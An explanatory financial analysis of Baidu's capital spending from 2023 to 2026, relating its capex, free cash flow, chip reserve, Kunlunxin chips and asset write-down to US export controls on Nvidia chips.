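# Baidu's capital spending on AI under US chip restrictions, 2023–2025

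## What Baidu reports as capital spending, and which chips it could buy

Baidu, a Chinese technology company founded in 2000, runs a leading search engine and earns much of its income from advertising. It also develops the ERNIE family of AI models, rents out computing power and AI models through its AI Cloud business, operates the Apollo Go robotaxi service and controls the video platform iQIYI.

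All of these businesses depend on data centres, and since 2022 the United States has limited which chips Chinese companies may buy for them. Baidu's spending on equipment rose by 35% in 2023, fell by 27% in 2024 and rose by 48% in 2025. Judging whether the chip limits caused these changes requires knowing what Baidu counts as equipment spending and which chips it could buy at each date.

### The reported figures

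Capital expenditure, or capex, is the cash a company spends in a period on long-lived assets such as servers, chips and buildings. Free cash flow is the cash from its operations minus capex. Baidu reports both at the foot of the cash flow table in its quarterly results, with separate columns for Baidu without iQIYI, iQIYI alone and the whole company. For the third quarter of 2025, Baidu's *Announcement of the Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Results* (2026) lists operating cash flow of RMB1,256 million and capex of RMB3,401 million, which leaves free cash flow of minus RMB2,145 million.

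The table below uses the whole-company column. The totals for 2022 and 2023 come from Baidu's annual results (Baidu, 2024), and the figures for the middle quarters of 2023 come from Baidu (2023). The figures for the middle quarters of 2024 come from Baidu's third-quarter release (Baidu, 2024), and those for the first half of 2025 come from its first- and second-quarter releases.

| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Full year (RMB million) | Change | Share of revenue |
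|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | – | 2,188 | 1,929 | 8,286 | – | 6.7% |
| 2023 | 1,295* | 2,706 | 3,529 | 3,660 | 11,190 | +35% | 8.3% |
| 2024 | 2,038 | 2,118 | 1,645 | 2,333 | 8,134 | −27% | 6.1% |
| 2025 | 2,900 | 3,800 | 3,401 | 1,972 | 12,073 | +48% | 9.4% |

*Full year minus the other three quarters.

All of the 2023 increase in capex came in the second half, when Baidu spent RMB7,189 million, up from RMB4,117 million a year earlier. Spending in the first half of 2023 was slightly below the RMB4,169 million total for the two blank quarters of 2022. Capex then fell to about RMB4 billion in each half of 2024 and rose to RMB6,700 million in the first half of 2025. By the last quarter of 2025, it had fallen below its level in the same quarter of 2024.

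Free cash flow is a poor guide to Baidu's capital spending. It was RMB17.9 billion in 2022, RMB25.4 billion in 2023, RMB13.1 billion in 2024 and minus RMB15.1 billion in 2025. Free cash flow and capex both rose in 2023 and both fell in 2024, even though higher capex by itself reduces free cash flow. Higher capex accounts for only RMB3.9 billion, or 14%, of the RMB28.2 billion drop in 2025, and weaker cash from operations accounts for the rest.

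### What the capex line covers

In its annual report for 2025, Baidu attributes its capital spending in all three years mainly to servers, network equipment and other computer hardware, bought to expand its network and support generative AI research. It gives no separate figure for AI. The audited accounts list search-engine servers and AI accelerators (the specialised chips that train and run AI models) together under "Acquisition of fixed assets". If a chip rule halved Baidu's purchases of accelerators, total capital spending would fall by less than half, but an outsider could not calculate the exact drop.

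iQIYI can safely be ignored. Its capex was RMB95 million in 2025, under 1% of the total, and its largest share in these four years was 2.1%, in 2022.

Payment dates matter more. Capex records cash, and Baidu lists separately the equipment that it has acquired but not yet paid for: RMB1,310 million for 2023, RMB1,819 million for 2024 and RMB1,638 million for 2025. If these are year-end balances, as is usual for this item, adding the change in unpaid bills to the cash gives a rough value for the equipment Baidu took on:

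- 2024: 8,134 + (1,819 − 1,310) = RMB8,643 million
- 2025: 12,073 + (1,638 − 1,819) = RMB11,892 million

On this measure, capital spending rose 38% in 2025, ten percentage points less than the headline figure. The increase is still large, but part of the reported swing comes from when Baidu paid its bills.

Some of the capital spending also only replaces worn-out equipment. Depreciation, the annual charge for ageing equipment, was RMB7.4 billion in 2023, RMB6.8 billion in 2024 and RMB7.7 billion in 2025. Capex exceeded depreciation by RMB3.8 billion, RMB1.3 billion and RMB4.3 billion in those years. By this crude measure, Baidu did little more than maintain its existing equipment in 2024.

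Baidu's reported capital spending excludes most leased capacity. The company leases data centre facilities, land and offices under operating leases, which are ordinary rental contracts. The rent reduces cash from operations, and therefore free cash flow, but is not counted as capex. The cost of these leases rose slowly, from RMB3.5 billion in 2023 to RMB3.9 billion in 2025, which is some evidence that Baidu did not make up for its lower capex in 2024 by renting many more data centres.

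Finance leases, which work more like buying on credit, were insignificant at the end of 2025 but may become significant. According to the Chinese summary in StatementDog's *百度 (BIDU) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, an investor site's transcript of Baidu's February 2026 earnings call, management planned to use finance leases and low-interest loans to fund AI investment. Accounting rules class repayments of principal on finance leases as financing, so capex could exclude servers that Baidu obtains through them.

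Baidu's reported capital spending also excludes orders it has not yet paid for. At the end of 2025 it had purchase commitments of RMB27.9 billion, of which RMB16.8 billion was due within a year. These commitments cover bandwidth, property management and video content as well as equipment, so the total is a weak indicator of future chip spending.

### Which Nvidia chips Baidu could buy

US export controls require a licence to sell advanced chips to China, and licences are often refused. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the controls. The main supplier they affect is Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use. Since 2025 the Chinese government has also influenced which chips Chinese companies buy.

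- 7 October 2022: BIS imposed a licence requirement on chips that combine high processing power with fast links to other chips, at 600 gigabytes per second or more. This covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions with slower links, which Chinese companies could buy without a licence for about a year.
- 17 October 2023: BIS dropped the test of link speed and judged chips by processing power, with a further test of how densely a chip packs that power. The main score multiplies trillions of operations per second by the length, in bits, of the numbers processed. A score of 4,800 or more triggers the licence requirement. The A800 has the same processing power as the A100, which scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, so the new rule covered both. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a score of 148 × 16 = 2,368.
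- December 2024 and January 2025: BIS restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need, and tightened the conditions under which chip factories abroad may produce advanced chips for Chinese designers. These steps bear on Chinese companies' own chips more than on purchases from Nvidia.
- April 2025: The US government told Nvidia on 9 April that the H20 would now need a licence as well, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed both notices in a filing to the US securities regulator.
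- July and August 2025: Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant licences for the H20. The first licences followed in August, alongside an arrangement for Nvidia to hand over 15% of the revenue.
- From 31 July 2025: China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying it. A US licence no longer meant a sale.
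- December 2025 and January 2026: President Trump announced on 8 December that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the proceeds. In January BIS replaced its presumption of refusal for such chips with case-by-case review.

Baidu's capex did not consistently fall when the rules tightened. It was high in the last quarter of 2023, just after the second rule, by which time Baidu had built up a reserve of chips. It fell in 2024, although Baidu still had chips it could buy, since the H20 needed no licence at any point that year. The highest quarter in the table is the second of 2025, when the US government closed off the H20. Payments can come well before or after delivery, so a single quarter proves little.

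The chips Baidu could buy were worse. The H20's performance score is less than half the A100's, though it has ample memory, which helps in running finished models. Weaker chips can raise or lower capital spending. A company that needs a given amount of computing power buys more chips and spends more, while one that finds the chips poor value waits or looks elsewhere.

### How Baidu's own chips enter the accounts

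Baidu also had its own AI chips, the first of which it introduced in 2018. It says it uses them for search, cloud services and Xiaodu, its smart-device business. In 2021 it turned the chip unit into a separate company, Kunlunxin, with outside investors, and the second-generation Kunlun chip went into mass production. In April 2025 Baidu presented a cluster of 30,000 P800s, the third generation of the chip. In November 2025 it announced two successors, the M100 for 2026 and the M300 for 2027.

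Baidu's *Voluntary Announcement* of December 2025 describes Kunlunxin as a "non-wholly owned" subsidiary. A month later, Baidu proposed to spin it off and list its shares separately. As long as Baidu controls Kunlunxin, it includes all of Kunlunxin's accounts in its own, including capital spending, whatever share other investors hold.

When Baidu buys an Nvidia chip, usually inside a finished server, the full price goes to an outside supplier and counts as capex, including Nvidia's profit and a contribution to its research costs. When Baidu's cloud business buys from Kunlunxin, the money stays inside the group. Baidu eliminates all transactions between group companies from its consolidated accounts, as is standard. The cash that leaves the group is what Kunlunxin pays outside manufacturers.

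As an example with invented prices, suppose Baidu wants 1,000 accelerators. If it buys them from Nvidia at RMB100,000 each, capex rises by RMB100 million. If its cloud business buys them from Kunlunxin at RMB70,000 each, and Kunlunxin pays outside manufacturers RMB40,000 to make each one, the cloud business spends RMB70 million and Kunlunxin makes RMB30 million before its other costs. The group accounts exclude this internal sale and the profit on it, and record the chips at the RMB40 million they cost to make, so the chips add at most RMB40 million to capex.

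A fair comparison must account for performance. If Baidu needs two Kunlun chips to do the work of one Nvidia chip, it spends RMB80 million, still less than the RMB100 million for Nvidia chips. At these prices, Baidu saves money as long as it needs fewer than two and a half Kunlun chips to replace each Nvidia chip. The salaries of Kunlunxin's engineers do not change the result, because Baidu records research and development as an expense when it occurs, apart from some software costs.

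The amount may be smaller still. Kunlunxin can also sell chips to outside customers, and companies normally treat goods made for sale as inventory, which they pay for out of operating cash flow. If Baidu's cloud business later takes some of those chips for its own data centres, the asset changes category but no new cash leaves the group. In the example, capex could include none of the RMB40 million Baidu paid for the 1,000 chips it installed. Free cash flow would be RMB40 million lower in either case, because it counts both kinds of payment.

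How far this happens at Baidu can only be inferred, because the elimination rule in its accounts is general and does not mention chips. But switching from Nvidia to Kunlunxin can lower reported capex without reducing the computing power Baidu installs.

Baidu's AI spending outside reported capex could be sizeable. In the operating section of its cash flow statement, "Other assets" used RMB0.7 billion of cash in 2023, RMB16.8 billion in 2024 and RMB22.4 billion in 2025. The increase began in 2024, the same year that reported capex fell, and the total for 2024 and 2025 was RMB39.2 billion, nearly twice Baidu's capex in those years. Inventory and advance payments to suppliers would normally fall under this item, but so would much that has nothing to do with AI, and the statement does not break it down.

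## The rise of 2023 and the fall of 2024

Baidu launched ERNIE Bot, a chatbot built on its ERNIE models, in March 2023. The company's capital spending nearly tripled between the first and fourth quarters of that year, but first-quarter spending was unusually low, a third below the previous quarter's. From the fourth quarter of 2022 to the fourth quarter of 2023, spending rose by 90%.

Baidu had two reasons to buy chips in 2023. It needed computing power to train ERNIE and to run it for a growing number of users. It also had reason to buy early, because chip buyers expected the United States to tighten its export controls, which it did in October. Baidu's accounts do not show how much it spent for each reason.

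In November 2023, Rong Luo, then chief financial officer, told analysts that Baidu's AI investment went mainly into computing power, which it records as capex, and that Baidu had devoted many chips to its new ERNIE models over the previous few quarters. In AllMind's machine-made transcript, *Q3 2023 Baidu Inc Earnings Call*, a Mizuho analyst asked whether this investment would accelerate. Luo replied that Baidu would commit more resources as more people used applications built on ERNIE.

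Luo was more specific on the next call, in February 2024. According to StatementDog's *百度 (BIDU) 2023 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, he said the money went mainly on chips and servers for training and inference (running a finished model). He also said capex rose 58% in 2023, apparently for Baidu Core, the company without iQIYI. That does not match the published accounts, in which the group's capex rose 35%, or 38% at most without iQIYI. Luo may have excluded buildings and other items unrelated to AI, in which case spending on servers rose faster than the total.

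### The Huawei order and the chip reserve

At least one purchase was a precaution against tighter rules. In August 2023 Baidu ordered 1,600 Ascend 910B chips, enough for 200 servers, from the Chinese company Huawei. The order was worth about RMB450 million, and Huawei had delivered about 1,000 of the chips by October. Reuters reported the deal on 7 November, citing two unnamed people (republished by The Hans India as *Baidu placed AI chip order from Huawei in shift away from Nvidia*, 2023). One of them said Baidu was preparing "for a future where they may no longer be able to purchase from Nvidia". Baidu and Huawei did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

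Reuters called the order tiny compared with what large Chinese technology companies had bought from Nvidia. If Baidu paid for all of it in 2023, the order made up 4% of that year's capex but about 15% of the increase over 2022.

Baidu had trained ERNIE mainly on Nvidia's A100. Reuters reported that the industry still saw Huawei's chips as far inferior to Nvidia's. A market analysis on TechPowerUp, a hardware news site, rated Huawei's 910B only slightly behind Nvidia's A800, but less efficient to use because of its different software. On either view, Baidu had good reason to prefer Nvidia's chips for as long as it could get them.

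Baidu's results statement of 21 November 2023 did not mention the export controls, as BusinessLIVE's *Baidu beats revenue estimates for third quarter* (2023) pointed out, although Alibaba and Tencent had discussed them a week earlier. On the call that day, an analyst from the investment bank Jefferies asked how the new rule would affect ERNIE Bot. Robin Li, Baidu's co-founder and chief executive, said the effect would be limited in the near term. He said Baidu had a substantial reserve of AI chips, enough to keep improving ERNIE Bot for "the next year or two", and that inference needed less powerful chips. But he admitted that difficulty getting the most advanced chips would inevitably affect the pace of AI development in China, and that the alternatives were not as good.

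Li expected the shortage to hurt Baidu's competitors more than Baidu. He told analysts that the controls would hold back customers who wanted to train their own models, and that they would turn to models such as ERNIE instead. The Asia Business Daily's *China's Baidu Posts Strong Q3 Results* reported his prediction that the shortage could lead to consolidation among China's language models, of which he counted more than 230.

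This sales argument depended on Baidu having enough chips, so Li had an interest in describing the reserve as ample. He did not say how many chips it held. In February 2024, three months after his first statement, he again said the reserve would last one or two years, which pushed back his time limit. Based on the two statements, the reserve would run out sometime between late 2024 and early 2026.

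### Making do with weaker chips

On the February 2024 call, an analyst from Bank of America Securities asked what the chip limits would make difficult and how Baidu would keep up with foreign companies. Li said the near-term impact was minimal, but that in the long run "we may not have access to the most cutting-edge ...", the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI. He argued that Baidu's software would compensate and that users would not notice.

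Tom's Hardware's *Baidu admits US sanctions on Nvidia and AMD GPUs mean it might* took the remark to mean that Baidu would have to rely on slower Chinese-made processors. That overstated the constraint in 2024, when Baidu could still buy Nvidia's H20.

Li based his case on what he called a four-layer architecture: computing infrastructure, the PaddlePaddle software framework used to build and train models, the ERNIE models, and applications. Because Baidu develops all four, it can adapt each to the others and get more work out of the same chips.

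One use of this is to combine chips from several makers. Training a large model means dividing the work among many chips that must repeatedly exchange results, so fast chips can end up waiting for slow ones. Different makers' chips also need different software. On the May 2024 earnings call, Li said that Baidu could now join GPUs from various vendors into a single cluster and train one language model on it, and that this worked very efficiently on clusters of hundreds and even thousands of GPUs (Equibles, *Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). A summary of the call by Longport, an investor site, adds that PaddlePaddle worked with more than 50 kinds of chip.

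Li reported further progress on each of the next two calls. In August, he said Baidu could combine GPUs from more vendors than before (South, 2024, *The Good, Bad and Ugly of Baidu’s 2Q 2024 Earnings*). In November, he said that mixing GPUs from different vendors now reduced throughput, the amount of work done in a given time, by no more than 5% (AllMind, *Q3 2024 Baidu Inc Earnings Call*).

The 5% is Baidu's own figure, and Li did not say what he was comparing the mixed cluster with. It also measures only the performance lost by mixing chips. Slower chips are still slow in a mixed cluster, so the technique gives Baidu more suppliers to choose from but does not by itself reduce the amount it has to spend.

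Cheaper inference can reduce capital spending. In November 2023 Li said that Baidu had cut the cost of running ERNIE by 98% since March, so the same hardware could answer about 50 times as many queries. By February 2024 ERNIE 3.5 cost about 1% as much to run as the March 2023 version. Baidu also introduced smaller models, which need less computing power for each answer, and a method of sending only the hardest parts of a query to its largest models.

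### Less spending, more use

Baidu reported that its capex fell 44% in the first quarter of 2024 from the quarter before. Capex was still well above its low level in the first quarter of 2023, so the year-on-year comparison does not show the decline. By the third quarter, capex was less than half what it had been a year earlier.

The table compares capex with Baidu Core's advertising revenue, AI Cloud revenue and the number of requests that other programs sent to ERNIE each day. The last three columns come from Baidu's results and the call transcripts.

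| Quarter | Capex (RMB million) | Advertising, change on a year earlier | AI Cloud, change on a year earlier | Daily requests to ERNIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2023 | 3,660 | +6% | +11% | 50 million (December) |
| Q1 2024 | 2,038 | +3% | +12% | 200 million (April) |
| Q2 2024 | 2,118 | −2% | +14% | 600 million (August) |
| Q3 2024 | 1,645 | −4% | +11% | 1.5 billion (November) |

AI Cloud kept growing, and generative AI's share of its revenue rose from 4.8% in the last quarter of 2023 to about 11% in the third quarter of 2024. Many of the requests to ERNIE came from Baidu's own products, such as search, so the number of requests is a better measure of use than of sales.

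Baidu's equipment did not shrink either. The book value of its fixed assets, which include buildings as well as servers, rose by 6% in the first nine months of 2024, from RMB27,960 million to RMB29,696 million, according to the balance sheet in Baidu's third-quarter release. Capex exceeded depreciation by RMB864 million in those months, which accounts for only half of the increase. The other half must have come from other sources, such as equipment Baidu had not yet paid for or chips it moved out of inventory.

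Management had not prepared investors for a fall. In February 2024 Luo said new investments in AI were inevitable, though he did not expect them to affect profits significantly. He also promised to give less money to non-strategic businesses.

In November 2024, with advertising under pressure, a Goldman Sachs analyst asked about Baidu's priorities for investment and capital allocation. Junjie He, the interim chief financial officer, said that AI remained the priority, that profit margins would go through a period of adjustment, and that in 2025 Baidu would direct resources to its fastest-growing opportunities. He did not explain why capex had fallen. AllMind's *BIDU Q3 2024 Earnings Call* contains no analyst question about the fall or about chip supply.

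### Why capex fell

Management did not explain the fall on that call, so the cause has to be inferred from the figures and from what executives said on other subjects. Four explanations are plausible: weak advertising made Baidu cautious, cheaper inference reduced its needs, the export controls blocked its supply, or it was using up the chips it had bought in 2023.

Advertising was weak. Baidu's executives warned in May 2024 that it might remain so in the coming quarters, and the second-quarter decline in ad revenue was the first since early 2023, according to TechNode's *Baidu ads revenue down 2% in Q2* (2024). Li blamed outside conditions and Baidu's decision to put AI answers into search, which left less space for ads. Baidu was also cutting costs. Baidu Core's headcount fell from about 35,000 at the end of 2023 to 31,000 in September 2024, and He credited "relentless focus on cost control"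 for supporting the third-quarter results.

However, the timing does not fit this explanation well, because capex fell most steeply in the first quarter of 2024, when advertising revenue was still growing. Baidu was not short of money either. Its cash and short-term investments fell from RMB205.4 billion to RMB144.5 billion in the first nine months of 2024, but its long-term deposits and similar investments rose by RMB63.9 billion, so the total rose slightly. It was also buying back an average of about US$1 billion of its shares a year, nearly as much as its capex in 2024.

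Cutting capex would have done little for profits in the short run, because companies spread the cost of servers over several years. If Baidu spreads it over five, buying RMB3.1 billion less equipment, the size of the fall in 2024, adds only about RMB0.6 billion to annual profit. In the third quarter, capex fell again and cash from operations was less than half that of a year earlier. Caution may help to explain that fall in capex, though this is an inference.

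Cheaper inference is a weaker explanation for the fall in capex. Baidu made its largest reported savings on inference, 98% to 99%, between March 2023 and February 2024, and for most of that time its capex was rising. Daily requests to ERNIE then grew 30-fold in eleven months, so Baidu would have had to cut the computing needed for each request by 97% to serve them with the same computing power.

Li reported a much smaller gain for 2024. ERNIE 4.0 Turbo, one of Baidu's main models, handled 48% more work on the same hardware than at its launch in June, so each request needed about a third less hardware. Smaller models and spare capacity may have covered the rest, but Baidu published no figures that would show whether they did.

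Lower costs also encouraged use. Baidu made three of its small models free in May 2024 and cut the prices of its two main models in July. Li named falling inference costs as one reason for the growth in requests. Efficiency probably let Baidu serve this growth with fewer new chips than it would otherwise have needed. It may also have reduced total spending, but that is a guess.

Li gave direct evidence of tight supply in May 2024, when he called the mixed-vendor cluster an important breakthrough "because of the limited availability of imported GPUs". Capex also dropped in the first full quarter after the October 2023 rule ended sales of the A800 and H800, which is consistent with a supply constraint. But tight supply need not mean lower spending, because Baidu could still buy the H20 and Chinese chips. In February Li had said that Baidu's reserve and the chips on the market were enough to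 run many applications. His statements are evidence that the best chips were scarce, but they do not show that Baidu tried to spend more in 2024 and could not.

The chip reserve explains more of the fall in spending than any other factor. Baidu had just bought enough chips for a year or two, so it could cut its purchases at once and still serve more customers, and it did. On the February 2024 call, a JPMorgan analyst recalled that management had earlier described a lag between buying chips and earning revenue from them. Capex recovered to RMB2,333 million in the last quarter of 2024, about a year after Li first gave his estimate.

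Even a small reserve could have had this effect. If Baidu brought forward RMB1.5 billion of purchases from 2024 to 2023, equal to 14% of its 2023 capex, that would account for the whole difference between the two years. The Huawei order makes up nearly a third of that amount. Without such a shift, Baidu would have spent about RMB9.7 billion in each year, 17% more than in 2022.

Li's statements show that the reserve existed, but he never said that Baidu bought less in 2024 because of it, so the link to lower spending is still an inference. The reserve explanation also overlaps with the supply explanation, because the export controls gave Baidu a reason to buy early and so could have lowered its 2024 capex even if no seller turned it away that year.

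## The rebound of 2025, the write-down and spending in 2026

Baidu's capex rose by RMB3.9 billion in 2025, the year the US government cut off access to the H20. About two thirds of the increase came in the first half, but spending in the second half was still 35% higher than a year earlier.

### Why spending rose without the H20

Part of the 48% rise in 2025 was a recovery from unusually low spending in 2024. Capex in 2025 was only 8% higher than in 2023. If Baidu had moved RMB1.5 billion of purchases from 2024 into 2023, as in the earlier example, its underlying spending would have been about RMB9.7 billion in each of those years, and the rise in 2025 would be 25%.

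Demand accounts for much of the rest. Revenue from AI Cloud Infra, the part of the cloud business that rents out computing power and models, grew by 34% in 2025 to RMB19.8 billion, according to Baidu. In the fourth quarter, subscription revenue from renting out AI chips was 143% higher than a year earlier. Baidu had to buy and install those chips before it could rent them out. In February 2025, Robin Li told a conference in Dubai that AI companies still needed to invest in data centres despite the cheap models of the Chinese start-up DeepSeek.

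Purchases of the H20 may explain some of the first-half figure. Baidu could buy the chip freely until 9 April, and bills for chips delivered before that date could have fallen due in the second quarter. Baidu also had the same reason to buy early as in 2023. But it does not break down its capex by chip, so this is a guess.

### The P800 as a substitute

In May 2025, about six weeks after the H20 notice, Dou Shen, who runs AI Cloud, told analysts that Chinese chips and increasingly efficient Chinese software would give the country's AI industry a strong foundation. He also said Baidu could build good applications without the most advanced chips. Shen had an interest in saying so, because his division rents out computing power that runs on Baidu's own chips.

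Li had some evidence for this. In April, Baidu had presented its cluster of 30,000 P800 chips, which he said could train models as large as DeepSeek's. Kunlunxin must have had most of those chips made before the H20 notice, so Baidu was already replacing Nvidia's chips when it lost access to the H20.

Kunlunxin also sold chips to outside customers. In August 2025 it won orders worth more than RMB1 billion from China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company. Chips for such orders normally count as inventory, so they would not have raised Baidu's capex.

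Baidu does not give the percentage of its computing that runs on Kunlunxin's chips. In November 2025 Shen said that the P800 handled the great majority of the company's inference, but it is unclear how much training the chip did. According to 财新网's *财报公告* (2026), a promotional article, Baidu's engineers later used an automated research system to speed up the ERNIE 5.5 Flash model on the P800, and in a test of fast responses the best version generated text about 6.2 times as fast as the starting version.

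If Shen's statement is right, the 48% rise probably understates how much computing power Baidu added, because its own chips cost it less than Nvidia's.

### Where the cash went

Weaker cash from operations caused most of the RMB28.2 billion fall in Baidu's free cash flow in 2025, and higher capex caused only a small part. Management, however, attributed the year's negative free cash flow to investment in AI.

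Baidu's accounts allow a rough split. Adjusted EBITDA is operating profit before depreciation and certain other charges, most of which involve no cash.

| Cause of the fall in free cash flow, 2024 to 2025 | RMB billion |
|---|---|
| Higher capex | 3.9 |
| Lower adjusted EBITDA | 10.2 |
| More cash absorbed by "Other assets", such as inventory and advance payments | 5.6 |
| Everything else, including tax, interest and unpaid bills | 8.4 |

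*Rounded; the last row is the remainder.*

Operating cash flow did include some AI costs. Baidu's cost of revenue rose by RMB6.3 billion in 2025, mainly because of its AI businesses. Depreciation and amortisation, which use no cash, rose by RMB1.1 billion across the whole company, so at least RMB5.3 billion of the increase came from other costs, such as electricity, bandwidth or hardware for customers.

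That RMB5.3 billion, the higher capex and the whole increase in "Other assets" add up to RMB14.8 billion, about half of the fall in free cash flow. This estimate is generous because "Other assets" also covers items unrelated to AI. But the remainder in the last row may include some AI spending, for example if cloud customers paid late.

Much of the drop in profit came from advertising. Revenue from the businesses that Baidu groups as AI-powered rose by RMB13.0 billion in 2025, but revenue from the rest of Baidu General Business, mostly traditional advertising, fell by RMB15.2 billion. More than half of the AI gain came from advertising in newer formats, so some of the money moved from one category to the other. Over the year, Baidu General Business's revenue fell 2% and its cost of revenue rose 15%.

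Operating cash flow was minus RMB6.0 billion in the first quarter of 2025 and minus RMB0.9 billion in the second, then positive for the rest of the year.

### The RMB16.2 billion write-down

In the third quarter of 2025 Baidu recorded an impairment of RMB16.2 billion and reported a net loss of RMB11.3 billion. An impairment lowers the recorded value of assets when a company no longer expects them to earn back their cost. Haijian He, the chief financial officer, told analysts that some of Baidu's infrastructure no longer met requirements for computing efficiency.

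This write-down was a non-cash charge, and Baidu's operating cash flow was positive in the quarter despite the loss. Baidu had already paid for the assets when it bought them, so counting the write-down as AI spending would count the same money twice.

In its results, Baidu describes the charge only as a loss on its "Core asset group", which excludes iQIYI, but its balance sheet allows a rough breakdown. Baidu began 2025 with fixed assets of RMB30.1 billion, acquired about RMB11.9 billion more and recorded about RMB7.7 billion of depreciation. That should have left RMB34.3 billion, but Baidu reported RMB26.3 billion, about RMB8 billion less. Servers, buildings and other fixed assets seem to account for about half of the write-down, and leases and other long-lived assets for the rest.

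The explanation He gave fits old servers better than scarce Nvidia chips, which should have kept their value while Chinese buyers could not replace them. Weak advertising may also have contributed to the write-down. US accounting rules require a company to compare the value of a group of assets with the cash it expects that group to earn, and Baidu's core business was earning less.

The write-down made later profits look better by leaving Baidu with less asset value to depreciate. As a result, depreciation and amortisation fell by RMB464 million between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. Adjusted operating profit rose by RMB762 million, so lower depreciation can account for about 60% of the improvement.

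On the same call, management said that Baidu had invested more than RMB100 billion in AI since it launched ERNIE Bot in March 2023. Baidu's entire capex from January 2023 to September 2025 was RMB29.4 billion, including equipment unrelated to AI. It spent about RMB61 billion on research and development over the same period, including RMB24.2 billion in 2023. Even if all of both had gone into AI, the total would be about RMB91 billion, and that counts some spending twice because research costs include depreciation on servers already covered by capex. To reach RMB100 billion, management must have counted other costs as well, such as running data centres, buying inventory or promoting AI products, so the figure is little help in estimating how many chips Baidu bought.

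### From a low quarter to a record one

Capex fell by 42% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, to RMB1,972 million. Baidu gave no reason in its results announcement. Chinese officials were discouraging purchases of the H20 at the time, and Baidu may have been waiting for better chips, either its own or Nvidia's. But spending tripled in the first quarter of 2026, which suggests that some of the fall reflected the timing of payments. Capex averaged RMB3.9 billion over those two quarters, 16% above the third quarter of 2025.

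The table shows Baidu without iQIYI because the latest figures exclude it. The figures for the first half of 2026 come from Baidu (2026), and those for the third quarter come from *百度三季度收入持平利润大降* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

| Quarter (RMB billion) | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow | AI Cloud Infra revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 1.5 | 3.4 | −1.9 | 4.2 |
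| Q4 2025 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 5.8 |
| Q1 2026 | 2.5 | 5.8 | −3.4 | 8.8 |
| Q2 2026 | 3.1 | 11.4 | −8.3 | 7.3 |
| Q3 2026 | 2.6 | 7.3 | −4.7 | 8.2 |

Baidu's capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 was almost as much as in the whole of 2025. Over the first nine months of 2026 it spent RMB24.5 billion, up from RMB10.0 billion in the same months of 2025. Free cash flow for the nine months was minus RMB16.3 billion, close to the figure for all of 2025. Unlike in 2025, the deficit came entirely from capital spending, because operations brought in RMB8.2 billion.

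Management pointed to demand for cloud computing. According to *BIDU (Trans)* (2026), Dolphin Research's notes on the August earnings call, Baidu expected AI Cloud Infra revenue to stay strong in the second half of the year and perhaps grow faster. GPU Cloud, which rents out AI chips by subscription, earned 283% more in the second quarter than a year earlier.

In its second-quarter release, Baidu did not name the chips it had bought. By then the US government was considering licences for the stronger H200 case by case, but the surge in spending is not evidence that Baidu obtained any. Kunlunxin's next chip, the M100, is also unlikely to explain the surge, because 东方财富网's *百度第三季度GPU云收入增长191%，昆仑芯M100预计年底前具备量产条件* (2026) reported in November that the chip was expected to be ready for mass production only by the end of the year. Any Kunlun chips that Baidu installed in those months were probably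 P800s.

Some of the money seems to have gone into leased assets. In the first half of 2026, Baidu's company-wide capex was RMB17.3 billion, but the book value of its fixed assets rose by only RMB2.2 billion. Depreciation was at most RMB4.5 billion, so Baidu added no more than about RMB6.7 billion of fixed assets, and more than RMB10 billion of capex went elsewhere.

Over the same six months, Baidu's leased assets doubled from RMB9.3 billion to RMB18.6 billion, while its lease liabilities rose by only RMB0.7 billion. A company that pays rent over several years normally records a liability about as large as the leased asset. Baidu appears to have paid for most of these leases up front and counted the payments as capex. Advance payments to equipment makers could explain part of the gap.

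Leased assets reached RMB25.3 billion by the end of September, and 凤凰网 noted that Baidu had not said what it was leasing. If the new leases are for servers or data centres, Baidu's capex figures for 2026 include items that those for earlier years mostly left out, and part of the increase comes from a change in how Baidu obtains computing power.

Baidu's bank loans also doubled, from RMB25.8 billion at the end of 2025 to about RMB51 billion in September 2026. It still held RMB276.6 billion of cash and investments, RMB17.5 billion less than at the end of 2025.

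Capex fell by 36% in the third quarter of 2026, while GPU Cloud revenue rose by 43% from the quarter before. According to DoNews' *百度：资本支出将严格聚焦于AI能力，AI云收入增速将保持在80%以上*, management this time gave an explanation, saying that growth was coming mainly from computing power Baidu already had and from fuller use of it. Executives planned to speed up new investment in 2027, as far as customer demand and the payback period allowed.

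In 2024, Baidu also served far more requests with less capex, after its purchases of 2023. The 2026 explanation makes it more credible that the chip reserve caused that earlier fall in capex, though it does not prove it. It also shows that Baidu's spending can drop sharply for a quarter without any new chip rule.

### How investors judged the spending

Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip subsidiary, was the main reason for optimism in late 2025. JPMorgan forecast that Baidu's chip sales would rise sixfold to RMB8 billion in 2026, and Macquarie estimated that Kunlunxin could be worth about US$28 billion. Both saw an opportunity for Chinese chip designers as Nvidia lost access to the Chinese market.

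Reuters reported in December 2025 that a recent private funding round had valued Kunlunxin at RMB21 billion (about US$3 billion), roughly a ninth of Macquarie's estimate. A separate listing would give the company a market price and a way to raise money for chips without drawing on Baidu's cash. In February 2026 He said the plan was progressing and would "unlock significant value for shareholders".

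Outsiders cannot easily check JPMorgan's sales forecast. On the August 2026 call, Li described growing demand for Kunlunxin's chips in more industries, according to KrASIA's *Baidu’s AI revenue share holds at 50%*. In November, management said that GPU Cloud, Kunlunxin and pay-per-use access to AI models together brought in more than half of AI Cloud Infra revenue, according to 东方财富网's *百度Q3电话会* (2026). Together they brought in more than RMB4.1 billion in the quarter, but this combined figure does not show how much came from chips.

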